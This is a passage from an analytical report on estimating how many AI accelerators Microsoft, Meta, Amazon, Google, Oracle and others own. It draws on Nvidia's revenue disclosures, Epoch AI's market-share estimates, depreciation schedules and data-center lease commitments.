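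- Microsoft, Meta and Oracle should spend on Nvidia hardware in a ratio of roughly 3:2:1, as their capex suggests. This keeps Microsoft at 21% and raises Meta from 11% to 13%.
- Oracle gets 7 to 8%, including the adjustment for its leased buildings.
- Amazon gains a point and Google loses one, because Bloomberg's latest estimate had Amazon ahead. Both then gain about two points to help bring the four cloud companies up to Nvidia's 50%.
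- For the quarter ending January 2026, all five shares shrink until they total 53%.

| Company | Share of data center revenue, 2024 | Share of data center revenue, 2025 | Implied spending in the year to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | $41 billion |
| Meta | 11% | 13% | $25 billion |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% | $17 billion |
| Google | 8% | 9% | $17 billion |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% | $14–15 billion |

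The adjustments don't fully explain the 9% figure for Amazon in Epoch AI's summary. Starting at 8% and adding one point and then two gives 11%, and the January reduction accounts for only part of the difference. Each point is worth about $1.9 billion, or 43,000 GPUs at $45,000 each.

Press reports of orders give a rough minimum for each company's share of Nvidia's data center revenue. The Information reported in January 2025 that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had each ordered at least $10 billion of racks with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. Ten billion dollars is about 5% of Nvidia's data center revenue for the year. Some of these orders were later delayed or canceled, but the companies presumably bought other Nvidia chips. Epoch AI considers a share of 5% or less unlikely for either Amazon or Google.

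Amazon's and Google's custom chips are easier to assign to owners. Epoch AI assigns all Trainium chips to Amazon and all TPUs through 2025 to Google, though Anthropic's direct orders complicate the TPU assignment from 2026. AMD's sales are harder to divide among buyers. Omdia estimated that in 2024 Meta bought about half of AMD's main AI chip, the MI300X, and Microsoft about 30%. Epoch AI considers both estimates high and gives Meta a range of 30 to 60% for 2025.

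### Where the ranges come from

Neither Nvidia's total chip sales nor any customer's share is known exactly, so Epoch AI gives each a range of plausible values. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value from each range and calculates every company's holdings. Epoch AI publishes the median result, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as its confidence interval. It sets wider ranges where it has less evidence, as for Oracle before 2025.

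Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that overlapping intervals are easy to misread. Suppose Nvidia sold between 8 million and 12 million H100e, of which company A bought 20% and company B 16%. A would have 1.6 million to 2.4 million and B 1.3 million to 1.9 million. These ranges overlap, but A has a quarter more than B whatever the total is.

The intervals also depend on Epoch AI's judgment about how wrong each input could be. They would be too narrow if, for example, Nvidia counted another company among its "large cloud service providers".

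### Correcting for bulk discounts

A company that accounts for 21% of Nvidia's revenue gets more than 21% of the chips if it pays less per chip than other buyers. Epoch AI therefore corrects its counts for the hyperscalers' discount of 5 to 10%.

Let p be the price that ordinary customers pay, d the hyperscalers' discount and h their share of the market. Hyperscalers pay p(1 − d) per chip, so the average price across all customers is:

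average price = h × p(1 − d) + (1 − h) × p = p(1 − h·d)

Dividing revenue by this average price undercounts the hyperscalers' chips. The correction is the average price divided by the price they actually pay:

correction = p(1 − h·d) ÷ p(1 − d) = (1 − h·d) ÷ (1 − d)

If hyperscalers buy half the chips (h = 0.5) at a 5% discount, the ratio of the average price to the price they pay is 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or 1.026. With a 10% discount, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or 1.056. In that case, if the ordinary price is $50,000, hyperscalers pay $45,000 and the average is $47,500. A hyperscaler spending $1 billion then gets about 22,200 chips, but dividing its spending by the average price gives about 21,100.

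The correction is smaller than the discount because the hyperscalers' own purchases lower the average price. If they make up 60% of the market, as Epoch AI's figures for 2025 suggest, the correction factor falls to between 1.02 and 1.04. Either way, the correction matters less than the uncertainty about market shares, since raising Oracle's share from 7% to 8% increases its chip count by 14%.

### The unnamed customers in Nvidia's annual report

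Nvidia's annual report gives the percentage of revenue from each of its largest customers without naming them. One customer accounted for 22% of total revenue in the year to January 2026 and another for 14%. These figures alone don't show whether the 22% customer is Microsoft.

However, these are direct customers, which buy from Nvidia itself. They include distributors, server manufacturers, and some cloud companies and AI developers. A hyperscaler that buys finished servers from a manufacturer is an indirect customer, and the chips in those servers count toward the manufacturer's percentage of Nvidia's revenue.

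The geographic figures in the same note show that the largest direct customer, at 22% of revenue, must be American. It bought about $47.5 billion from Nvidia, which sorts revenue by where customers have their headquarters. All Taiwanese customers together, probably including the large server maker Foxconn, bought only $42.3 billion, and Chinese customers bought $19.7 billion. The American customer could be a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, or a hyperscaler buying for itself.

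More recent percentages have the same problem. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) reports that three direct customers, none of which Nvidia named, made up 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue in the six months to July 2026.

Nvidia also uses purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data to estimate how much indirect customers buy. It attributes 76% of the data center revenue from Taiwanese customers to end customers in the United States and Europe. Adding the percentages for direct and indirect customers would count the same chips twice, once for the server maker and again for the company that ends up with them.

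Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's statements about large cloud companies include indirect purchases. This is reasonable, because so much hardware passes through server makers that the cloud companies could hardly reach 50% through direct purchases alone. But it means the total Epoch AI divides up is partly Nvidia's own estimate. Nvidia is better placed than any outsider to make that estimate, but outsiders can't check it.

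### Chips sold but not yet running

Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its direct customer. If that customer is a server maker, the chips still have to be built into servers, shipped to a data center and installed, which can take months. Epoch AI's ownership figures don't correct for these delays, so they may credit a hyperscaler with chips that are still at a factory.

The delay between selling a chip and putting it into service matters more when sales grow faster. Nvidia's data center revenue was $75.2 billion in the quarter ending April 2026, $89.0 billion in the next and $107.6 billion in the one after that. If chips take a quarter to enter service, 40% of the hardware sold over those nine months was not yet running when they ended. Nvidia warns in its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* that shortages of data centers,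 energy or capital could delay its customers' deployments, which would lengthen the wait.

The count excludes chips that Nvidia still holds. Its inventory was worth $21 billion in January 2026, about 30% of a quarter's sales, and grew to $25.8 billion by April.

### The quarter with no named owner

Epoch AI attributes around 60% of all Nvidia compute to the five hyperscalers. It makes separate estimates for CoreWeave, Chinese customers and xAI, the AI developer now owned by SpaceX. That leaves roughly a quarter of the total, for which Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown.

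Dozens of smaller neoclouds may own most of that quarter. Some of them serve "sovereign AI" projects, which governments promote to build up computing in their own countries. Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data center revenue to such projects, but companies usually own the hardware. Tesla is one of the few other owners to publish a number, reporting 120,000 H100e for AI training in September 2025. Some of the remainder may have been smuggled into China.

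This gap makes it hard to establish how much compute a developer can use. If a developer rents from a small private neocloud, the chips are in Nvidia's total but not under any name that would connect them to the developer.

### Nvidia's November 2026 results

Nvidia now publishes more about its customers than it did when Epoch AI set its 2025 shares. In May, Nvidia (2026) began splitting data center revenue into "Hyperscale", which covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and "ACIE", which covers AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises.

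On November 17, Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data center revenue for the quarter ending October 25, up 110% from a year earlier. Hyperscale accounted for $60.1 billion of this and ACIE for $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Hyperscale's share was therefore 56%, close to its 55% share in the July quarter, when Hyperscale brought in $48.7 billion and ACIE $40.3 billion (Chen, 2026, in *Chart*).

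The 56% and the "slightly over 50%" of January 2026 probably cover different companies, so the higher figure may not mean that the same companies' share rose. ACIE revenue grew 195% over the year, so it was about $16 billion in the October 2025 quarter, which leaves $35 billion, or 69%, for Hyperscale. If Hyperscale meant the same five companies, their purchases would have fallen from $35 billion to about $33 billion in the January quarter, but Nvidia said at the time that hyperscaler revenue had increased. The new category therefore seems to include more than the five, unless Nvidia has revised its estimates of who received the chips.

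The growth of ACIE also makes it risky to reuse the 2025 shares. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in August that customers other than hyperscalers would make up roughly half of the data center business (Estrada 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). If Microsoft still accounted for 21% of Nvidia's sales, it would have spent $22.6 billion with Nvidia in the latest quarter, half of its $45.2 billion capex. In 2025, its spending with Nvidia was about 37% of its capex. The increase to half is possible because Microsoft has shifted its budget toward chips and other short-lived equipment, but its share of Nvidia's sales may also have fallen.

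### Testing Oracle's share at Abilene

Oracle's share is the least certain of the five because few analysts cover its chip purchases. Epoch AI tested it against the Abilene campus, Oracle's largest data center project in 2025.

A share of 7 to 8% implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. A rough calculation gives nearly the same number. Nvidia had about $131 billion of data center revenue in the first three quarters of its financial year, and 7.5% of that is $9.9 billion. At $50,000 per GB200 chip and 2.5 H100e per chip, $9.9 billion buys about 490,000 H100e.

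In its separate tracking of data centers, Epoch AI estimated that Abilene had about 100,000 Blackwell chips, or 250,000 H100e, by September 2025. If so, half of Oracle's purchases went to one site. Epoch AI finds this plausible because OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer but Oracle also rents AI hardware to others, such as ByteDance.

This comparison does not account for deployment delays. If chips took a quarter to enter service, only those bought in the first two quarters would have been running by September. Based on Nvidia's revenue, those chips amount to about 300,000 H100e, and Abilene would have had more than four-fifths of them. This is still possible, but it would leave little for Oracle's other customers.

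The test is better at ruling out a low share than a high one. At a 3.5% share, Oracle would have bought about 250,000 H100e and sent all of it to Abilene. At 15%, it would have bought a million H100e, and the other 750,000 could have been in data centers that Epoch AI doesn't track. The better argument against 15% is that the other cloud companies' shares would have to shrink to keep the total near Nvidia's 50% figure.

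### How independent the two methods are

Epoch AI used capex to set some of the shares, so part of the agreement between the chip counts from the seller's revenue and the buyer's capex comes from using the same data. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence for both counts than it would be if they were independent.

Checking Oracle's share against Oracle's capex would be the clearest case of circularity, because the share comes almost entirely from comparing that capex with Meta's and Microsoft's. Only the Abilene comparison tests Oracle's share with different evidence. Epoch AI also raised Meta's share to fit capex.

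Microsoft is a fairer test because capex did not change its estimated share. The analysts' estimates give a share of 21% and Epoch AI's direct capex model gives 18%, a difference of about $6 billion a year. The two figures would be less independent if the analysts had also used Microsoft's capex in their estimates.

Nvidia's total revenue is reported separately from the buyers' accounts, so analysts can use it to limit the capex method's combined estimate for all buyers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft reported $210 billion of capex for the third quarter of 2026. Applying the middle-case shares for Alphabet to all four gives $92 billion of spending on AI servers. Nvidia's Hyperscale revenue in roughly the same quarter was $60.1 billion, including sales to Oracle. Unless timing differences explain part of the gap, the four companies would have had to spend at least $32 billion on TPUs,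 Trainium, AMD chips and server parts from other suppliers. That is possible given how many of their own chips Google and Amazon use, but an analyst who assumed that the whole $92 billion went to Nvidia would overstate the four companies' purchases from it by more than half.

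## What depreciation reveals about the age and size of a fleet

Capital expenditure and supplier revenue measure what a company buys in a given period. To estimate a whole fleet from them, an analyst has to add up several years of purchases and guess how many of the older machines are still running. Depreciation reflects the fleet more directly, because each year's charge covers every machine in service that the company has not fully written off.

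Most large buyers use straight-line depreciation. They take an asset's cost, subtract the price they expect to sell it for at the end of its useful life (the residual value), and charge the rest in equal amounts over that life.

### Size, age and new equipment

Take a company that buys $60 billion of servers with a six-year life and no residual value. It charges $10 billion a year. An outsider who sees only the charge and the useful life can work back to the cost:

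cost of the fleet = yearly depreciation × useful life

This assumes that all the equipment has the same useful life, that none of it is fully depreciated and that its residual value is zero. If the company expected to resell the servers for $6 billion, it would charge $9 billion a year, and the formula would give $54 billion.

The average age comes from the depreciation that has built up so far:

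average age = useful life × accumulated depreciation ÷ original cost

Multiplying a fleet's useful life by the share of its cost already depreciated gives an estimate of its average age. If a company buys $60 billion of machines and depreciates them evenly over six years, it will have charged $20 billion after two years. That is a third of the cost, and a third of six years is two years, which matches the machines' actual age. The formula assumes that the useful life hasn't changed and that no machine has stayed in use beyond it.

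The third calculation estimates the equipment that entered service during a year:

new equipment = rise in original cost + original cost of equipment retired

If the total cost of a company's servers rises from $60 billion to $75 billion while it scraps $5 billion of old ones, it has added $20 billion of new ones. Leaving out the retirements would give $15 billion, which is a quarter too low.

The inputs are in different parts of the accounts. The note on accounting policies gives useful lives, often as a range. The property note gives the original cost of each class of asset, but usually only one total for accumulated depreciation. Amazon's note, reproduced by the filings site edgar.tools (2026), lists $172.5 billion of servers and networking equipment at cost at the end of 2025. Accumulated depreciation on all of Amazon's property and equipment, including its warehouses, was $177.1 billion.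 Because that total exceeds the cost of the servers and networking equipment, it puts no useful limit on their age. Companies also rarely report retirements by class.

### Meta's servers from 2020 to 2025

Meta is a good company to test these calculations on. Shivaram Rajgopal (2026) chose to reconstruct Meta's chip fleet in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* because the company does not rent computing power to outsiders and has said more about its chip counts than its rivals have. Meta also reports servers and network assets on a separate line. The figures below come from Stock Analysis on Net's *Analysis of Property, Plant and Equipment* and, for 2025, from edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*.

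| End of year | Servers and network assets, at cost | Rise over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20.5 billion | |
| 2021 | $25.6 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 2022 | $34.3 billion | $8.7 billion |
| 2023 | $46.8 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | $68.4 billion | $21.6 billion |
| 2025 | $98.0 billion | $29.6 billion |

Meta's equipment line grew by $51.2 billion in 2024 and 2025, so at least 52% of the equipment, by cost, had been in service for less than two years. The share is higher if Meta also replaced old machines in that time. Newer chips provide more computing per dollar, so equipment under two years old probably made up an even larger share of Meta's computing capacity.

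The same figures give a range for the average age. If Meta kept everything it had at the end of 2020, and those machines dated on average from mid-2019, the average age at the end of 2025 was 2.7 years. If Meta replaced all of those machines at an even pace over the next five years, the average age was 1.9 years.

Accumulated depreciation, which was $57.3 billion for all of Meta's property, gives a wider range. If all of it is assigned to servers with a 5.5-year life, their average age is 3.2 years. Spreading it evenly over everything except land and construction in progress gives 1.8 years, which is probably too low because servers depreciate faster than buildings.

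Accumulated depreciation can also be used to estimate retirements, because it falls when equipment is retired. The opening balance plus the year's depreciation, minus the closing balance, is roughly the amount of equipment retired. Meta began 2024 with about $33 billion of accumulated depreciation, charged $15.3 billion that year according to the investment newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet, and ended with $43.3 billion, so about $5 billion had left the books. Meta's new server equipment in 2024 therefore came to between $21.6 billion, if none of the retired equipment was servers, and nearly $27 billion, if all of it was fully depreciated servers.

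If half the money went on AI systems at $35,000 per GPU, Meta would have added between 308,000 and 380,000 accelerators. Half is the minimum share suggested by Meta's and Microsoft's spending with Nvidia that year. The range includes the 340,000 Hopper chips Meta had planned to buy, but a higher AI share would push the estimate well above that number.

The figures for 2025 are harder to reconcile. Epoch AI's shares imply that Meta spent about $25 billion with Nvidia, which would leave less than $5 billion of the $29.6 billion rise for ordinary servers, storage and other suppliers' parts. Either Meta also retired a lot of equipment, or many of the Nvidia systems were not yet in service at the end of the year. Meta's construction in progress rose by $23.7 billion in 2025, which is large enough to include many such systems.

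### What lives the companies use

The first two calculations depend on the useful life of servers, which management chooses. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses wrote off servers over three or four years in 2017 and had all moved to six by 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The table shows current useful lives for the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave. Most entries come from annual reports collected in *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026). The effect of Amazon's 2024 change is from Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, and Oracle's change is from Behind the Balance Sheet.

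| Company | Useful life of servers | Recent change, reason given and effect |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five to six years | Raised from five to six in January 2024, cutting that year's depreciation by $3.2 billion. Lowered to five for some equipment in January 2025 because technology, especially AI, was developing faster, adding $1.4 billion |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None in the latest annual report |
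| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Raised to 5.5 for most servers and network assets in January 2025, cutting that year's depreciation by $2.9 billion |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None in the latest annual report |
| Oracle | Six years | Raised from five in June 2024 after a review of useful lives |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five in January 2023, cutting that year's expenses by $20 million |

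None of these companies reports a separate useful life for GPUs. Microsoft's range is too wide to be much use on its own, since a $10 billion annual depreciation charge could come from $20 billion of equipment with a two-year life or $60 billion with a six-year life.

When a company changes the useful life of its servers, it applies the new one only to future charges. Suppose the company with $60 billion of servers decides after two years that they will last five years in total instead of six. It then has $40 billion left to charge over three years, so the yearly charge rises from $10 billion to $13.3 billion even though the company has added no chips.

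To estimate the fleet's original cost, an analyst should multiply the new annual charge of $13.3 billion by the three remaining years and add the $20 billion already charged, which gives about $60 billion. Multiplying the new charge by the full five-year life gives $66.7 billion, and an analyst who missed the change and still used six years would get $80 billion. At $45,000 per accelerator, these errors would overstate the fleet by about 148,000 and 444,000 chips.

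When a company discloses the effect of a change, an outsider can also estimate how much equipment it covered:

extra yearly charge = original cost × (old life − new life) ÷ (old life × (new life − age))

In the example, this is $60 billion × 1 ÷ (6 × 3), or $3.3 billion. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* put the effect of its 2025 change at $1.4 billion but describe the affected equipment only as "a subset". If that equipment was in use all year and between zero and two years old, it cost roughly $25 billion to $42 billion. Amazon's servers and networking equipment averaged about $143 billion during the year, so the subset was between a sixth and a third of the total.

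The range is weaker evidence of the size of Amazon's AI fleet than of how much equipment Amazon expected to replace sooner. Amazon gave the pace of AI development as the reason for the change, but AI may have shortened the life of ordinary servers too, for example by making the space and power they occupy more valuable.

A company's total depreciation can hide a change to the useful life of its servers if the lives of other assets change too. On the day Amazon shortened the life of some servers, it also raised the life of heavy equipment from ten years to 13. It expected the equipment change to add about $0.9 billion to operating income in 2025, according to its annual report for 2024, as reproduced by CapEdge. It expected the server change to reduce operating income by $0.7 billion, according to *Amazon revises server lifespan amid AI shift, impacting 2025 earnings* (Usvyatsky, 2025). The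 two changes therefore nearly offset each other in Amazon's total depreciation.

Even a change in the useful life of buildings can distort a chip count. In July 2026, Microsoft began depreciating its data centers and offices over 25 years instead of 15, which Hood attributed to its operating history and expected use of the buildings, CFO Dive reported. A lease usually counts as a finance lease if it covers at least 75% of the asset's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so the change makes it an operating lease, which Microsoft's capex excludes.

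Hood said that more of Microsoft's future data center leases would shift in this way, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. Quartz (2026) reported that the change lowered Microsoft's capex forecast for 2026 from about $190 billion to $175 billion. With the inputs used for Microsoft's October cut, the capex formula would convert that $15 billion reduction into 187,500 fewer chips, even though the change involved no hardware.

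### The dispute over six years

In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the hyperscalers of understating depreciation, calling it "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He argued that Nvidia releases new products every two to three years, yet its customers had been lengthening the useful lives they assign to their equipment. He estimated that depreciation would be $176 billion too low between 2026 and 2028. He was especially critical of Meta and Oracle, according to Roytburg (2025), *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*.

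The analyst Brightman makes a similar case from the earnings of Nvidia's H100. By his figures, reported in Fortune (2026), an H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, but by the fourth year it was losing over $4,400, a return of minus 34%. He concludes that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years, by which he means that a chip's revenue no longer covers its operating costs, the cost of capital and the yearly share of its purchase price.

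However, an owner who has already paid for a chip has no reason to switch it off just because it fails that test. Brightman's percentages imply that he measured returns against a base that fell by about $6,700 a year, which matches straight-line depreciation of a $40,000 chip over six years. If the loss in the fourth year includes that charge, the H100 still brought in about $2,000 more than its other costs, so scrapping it would have made the owner worse off even though it had become a poor investment.

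The companies and their defenders say older chips remain useful. According to Rajgopal, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said at the DealBook Summit in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. SiliconANGLE argued that an estimated life of two to three years was too short because hardware bought for training can later be used for inference (running finished models for users).

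Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, defends the companies on accounting grounds. Useful life is how long a company expects to use an asset, so two companies with the same server can both be right to choose different lives. Residual values also narrow the difference in their charges, because a company that plans to sell the server after three years should subtract the expected sale price from the cost it depreciates, while one that keeps it for six may expect to get nothing for it. Cooper adds that managers have some reason to be realistic, because overestimating an asset's life eventually leads to higher charges or a loss on early retirement.

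These points rebut the charge of fraud better than the charge of optimism, because a company can honestly expect its GPUs to last six years and be wrong. Zeoli (2026) takes a middle position in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, arguing that six years is a reasonable life but that a GPU earns most of its money early on. If so, equal yearly depreciation charges would be too low at first and too high later, even if every chip lasted six years.

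Rental and resale prices would be better evidence than either side's general arguments, because they don't depend on management's forecasts. As Rajgopal says, old chips that still rent for good prices are still useful. But few AI chips are resold, and prices swing with shortages and gluts. High rents on old chips during a shortage don't show that rents will stay high for six years. A low resale price can also understate a chip's value to a company like Meta, which may get more from using it in its own advertising business than any buyer would pay.

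Most of this matters little for counting chips. If Burry is right, the hyperscalers' profits are overstated by $176 billion over three years, but they own the same number of machines. A fall in the market value of chips doesn't usually show up in the accounts. Under US rules, a company writes equipment down only if the undiscounted cash it expects from using and eventually selling the equipment is less than the equipment's book value. Companies usually apply this test to a group of assets, so one outdated chip model may not trigger a write-down.

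The dispute does affect the count when an analyst adds up past purchases and uses the chips' useful life to decide when to drop them from the total. This cutoff is easy to apply, but it works only if companies retire chips at around that age.

### When chips leave the fleet

Cloud providers' retirement dates suggest that chips can run for longer than six years. Google Cloud shut down its last Nvidia P100 instances in September 2026, nine years after the chip launched, according to Zeoli. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 at eight years, and both clouds dropped the K80 at about seven. None of these retirements happened because the chips had stopped working. Nvidia removed support for the V100's generation from its CUDA programming software in August 2025, a month before Azure dropped the chip.

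These ages run from each model's launch, so they overstate how long a typical chip was in service. A cloud company may have bought its last V100s two or three years after launch, and it may have removed most of its V100s well before it closed the service.

Physical failure removes few chips. Zeoli cites the Delta cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which had 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. Its operators replaced four A100s and two H100s, or 0.36% and 0.82% per year. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements in less than five months, but even a loss of 0.82% every year would leave 95% of a fleet after six years.

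The much higher failure rate often cited from Meta's Llama 3 training run counts interruptions to the job, and most memory errors need only a restart and a switch to spare memory. Meta recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs or their memory caused 220 of these, or about nine per hundred chips a year. Subtracting 9% of the chips each year would leave only 57% of the fleet after six years, far less than the replacement data imply.

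The decision to retire chips is mostly economic. An owner with spare power and space can keep an old chip for as long as its revenue covers its running costs. An owner who is short of power may remove it much earlier, because a newer chip does more work with the same electricity. The useful life used for depreciation reflects the company's plans when it chose that figure, and the accounts don't show which chips it later removed.

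### Hard cases for the calculations

Fully depreciated chips that are still running add nothing to the yearly depreciation charge. If $12 billion of a $60 billion fleet is past its six-year depreciation life, the company records $8 billion of depreciation a year, and the size formula gives $48 billion. The age formula also understates the fleet's age, because it counts a nine-year-old chip as six years old.

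The cost line in the property note can help show how much old equipment remains. Amazon's explicitly includes the original cost of fully depreciated assets, so comparing it with an estimate based on the yearly depreciation charge should give a rough figure. However, the note doesn't distinguish servers in use from those waiting to be scrapped.

For now, missing old chips causes only a small error when the count is in H100e. Nvidia rated the V100 at 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 0.06 H100e, so 100,000 of them come to about 6,300 H100e. Around 2,500 GB200 chips would match that. The error will grow when the large H100 purchases of 2023 and 2024 reach the end of their accounting lives. With a five-year life, the first of those chips will drop out of the yearly depreciation charge in 2028.

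Chips in storage cause the opposite problem, because they are the newest in the fleet and their owners don't depreciate them yet. At the end of 2025, Alphabet had $78.6 billion of assets not yet in service, up from $50.6 billion a year earlier, according to edgar.tools (2026). Its assets in service had cost $266.5 billion. Meta's construction in progress was $50.5 billion. If half of that was servers, Meta had about a quarter more server equipment than the $98.0 billion on its main server line.

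These machines can't run anything yet, so an estimate of what a developer could have computed last year should leave them out, but an estimate of what it will be able to compute next year should include them.

When a company doesn't report servers separately, its depreciation charge mixes them with longer-lived assets, which distorts estimates of its server holdings. Suppose a company has $60 billion of servers with a six-year life and $40 billion of buildings with a 20-year life. Its total charge is $12 billion a year, and multiplying that by six gives $72 billion of servers, which is 20% too high. Alphabet's data centers have useful lives of seven to 40 years, so an outsider can't pick one correct life for the rest of the pool.

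Alphabet says servers and network equipment made up about 60% of its technical infrastructure by cost at the end of 2025. Technical infrastructure is only part of the $266.5 billion of assets in service, so this equipment cost less than $160 billion. Rounding adds further uncertainty, since each percentage point could be worth up to $2.7 billion.

Amazon has reported servers on their own line only since 2024. Before that, it included them in "other equipment", which Stock Analysis on Net's *Analysis of Property, Plant and Equipment* for Amazon puts at $185.0 billion at the end of 2023. A year later, servers and networking made up 52% of the three lines that replaced it. Applying that share to 2023 gives about $96 billion of servers and networking equipment, which is probably too high if they grew faster than the rest. An outsider therefore can't confidently measure how much server equipment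 Amazon added in 2024, an important year for AI purchases.

International standards require a company to depreciate each significant component of an asset over its own life, but US rules do not, as Cooper points out. A US company could therefore depreciate the chips in a system over the same period as the longer-lasting parts around them, which would make the yearly charge a poor guide to the age and size of its chip fleet.

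Retiring equipment early can make a fleet seem to grow when it is shrinking. When a company decides to scrap equipment ahead of schedule, it spreads the remaining book value over the short time left, which temporarily raises depreciation. Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges when it decided to retire some equipment early. An analyst who left that sum in the yearly charge and multiplied the total by six would overestimate Amazon's fleet by about $5.5 billion.

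## Reading capacity from data-center lease and purchase commitments

Leases and purchase contracts show what a company has agreed to pay for later, sometimes years before the building or the server exists, whereas capital expenditure, supplier revenue and depreciation concern hardware that someone has already bought. An outsider can convert lease commitments into megawatts and then into a rough number of chips. The estimate depends heavily on how long the leases run and whether the rent includes the chips, and companies rarely disclose either clearly.

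### What a tenant has to disclose

For leases that have begun, the liability on the tenant's balance sheet is the present value of future rent. A table in the notes lists the payments behind that liability, year by year for five years and then as a single sum for all later years. The notes also give a total for leases that have not yet begun, usually with a range of start dates and terms.

At the end of June 2025, Microsoft had $86.0 billion left to pay on leases that had begun. Subtracting $17.0 billion of interest gives a lease liability of $69.0 billion. Microsoft had committed another $92.7 billion to leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers. Companies don't discount this second group of payments, so the $92.7 billion is comparable to the $86.0 billion rather than the $69.0 billion.

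The total for leases not yet commenced can be hard to find because companies report it in different places. According to *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), Microsoft puts it directly under the table of lease payments, Meta puts it in the note on commitments, and Amazon gives it a line in a table of commitments by year. Because the total can cover both operating and finance leases, some accounting changes affect it less than they affect capex. When Microsoft changed the accounting lives of its buildings in July 2026, its capex forecast fell, but the rent it had promised to pay did not.

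Some data center contracts do not appear in the lease notes because the customer treats them as services and records the cost as an expense. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Data Center Craze Demands Lease Accounting Judgment Calls* (2026) reports that the payment company PayPal includes data centers among its leases, while Block, another payment company, treats the cost of similar third-party facilities as a product development expense.

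### Why a short first term shrinks the total

Many leases let the tenant renew. The tenant counts rent for the renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew. In *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, Gonzales and Drake (2026), accounting analysts at the credit rating agency Moody's, take this to mean a probability above 70%.

US data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, and tenants could often predict whether they would renew. AI is shortening initial lease terms. A hyperscaler may wait two or three years for a building and then fill it with equipment that lasts four to six years. Renewing the lease would probably mean buying another generation of hardware, so a company can honestly say it isn't reasonably certain to renew. Landlords often accept a short initial term because the tenant or another company guarantees part of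 their investment.

Suppose a 500-megawatt building rents for $1.8 million per megawatt per year, or $900 million a year. A 15-year lease adds $13.5 billion to the tenant's commitments. A four-year lease with options to stay for 20 years, the terms Meta has in Louisiana, adds only $3.6 billion. An analyst who saw the $3.6 billion and assumed a 15-year term would estimate the building's capacity at 133 megawatts.

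The opposite mistake is to count the renewal payments but leave the renewal years out of the term. The developer Hut 8 has a lease at its River Bend site worth about $7.0 billion over a 15-year base term, or up to $17.7 billion with renewals, according to Hudson Labs' *Oracle Has $260B of Data Center Leases Off Its Balance Sheet*. At $1.8 million per megawatt-year, the base term implies about 260 megawatts. Dividing $17.7 billion by the same 15 years would give 656 megawatts.

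### How fast the commitments have grown

At the end of 2025, the five US hyperscalers had committed to $969 billion of future lease payments. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not yet commenced, up from $231 billion a year earlier. Gonzales told Fortune (2026) that the $662 billion was "yet to be on the balance sheet", and that the companies had not avoided a liability through clever structuring.

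Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026) put the total above $700 billion in March, after Microsoft and Meta each added nearly $50 billion in a quarter. Sean's count, which covers the same five companies as Moody's, had reached about $1.3 trillion by November, almost twice the figure for the end of 2025.

| Company | Earlier total | Later total | Start dates | Lease terms |
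|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $92.7 billion, June 2025 | $329.1 billion, June 2026 | Fiscal 2027 to 2033 | 1 to 20 years |
| Meta | $103.8 billion, December 2025 | $355.7 billion, September 2026 | Late 2026 to 2036 | Up to 30 years |
| Oracle | $248 billion, November 2025 | $260 billion, May 2026 | Fiscal 2027 to 2029 | 15 to 19 years |
| Alphabet | $42.6 billion, September 2025 | $130.5 billion, September 2026 | 2026 to 2031 | 1 to 26 years |

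The start dates and terms apply to the later totals. BTW Media reported Microsoft's figure for June 2026, and *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives the September figures for Meta and Alphabet. Amazon's figure was $164.9 billion at the end of September.

Microsoft and Oracle have both filed reports since the dates in the table. Subtracting the September figures for Meta, Alphabet and Amazon from Sean's total leaves about $653 billion for Microsoft and Oracle together, up from $589 billion in May and June. If Oracle's total stayed at $260 billion, Microsoft's rose to about $393 billion. Microsoft's lease start dates now run to fiscal 2034, a year later than before, so it has probably signed leases for sites that will open later.

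Meta's commitments totaled $182.9 billion at the end of March, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its quarterly report. They rose to $279.0 billion by the end of June and $355.7 billion by the end of September. BTW Media reported that Meta signed about $68 billion of data center leases in July, equal to nearly nine-tenths of the third quarter's increase.

But these increases are not the same as new leases:

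closing total = opening total + new leases − leases that began ± changes to existing leases

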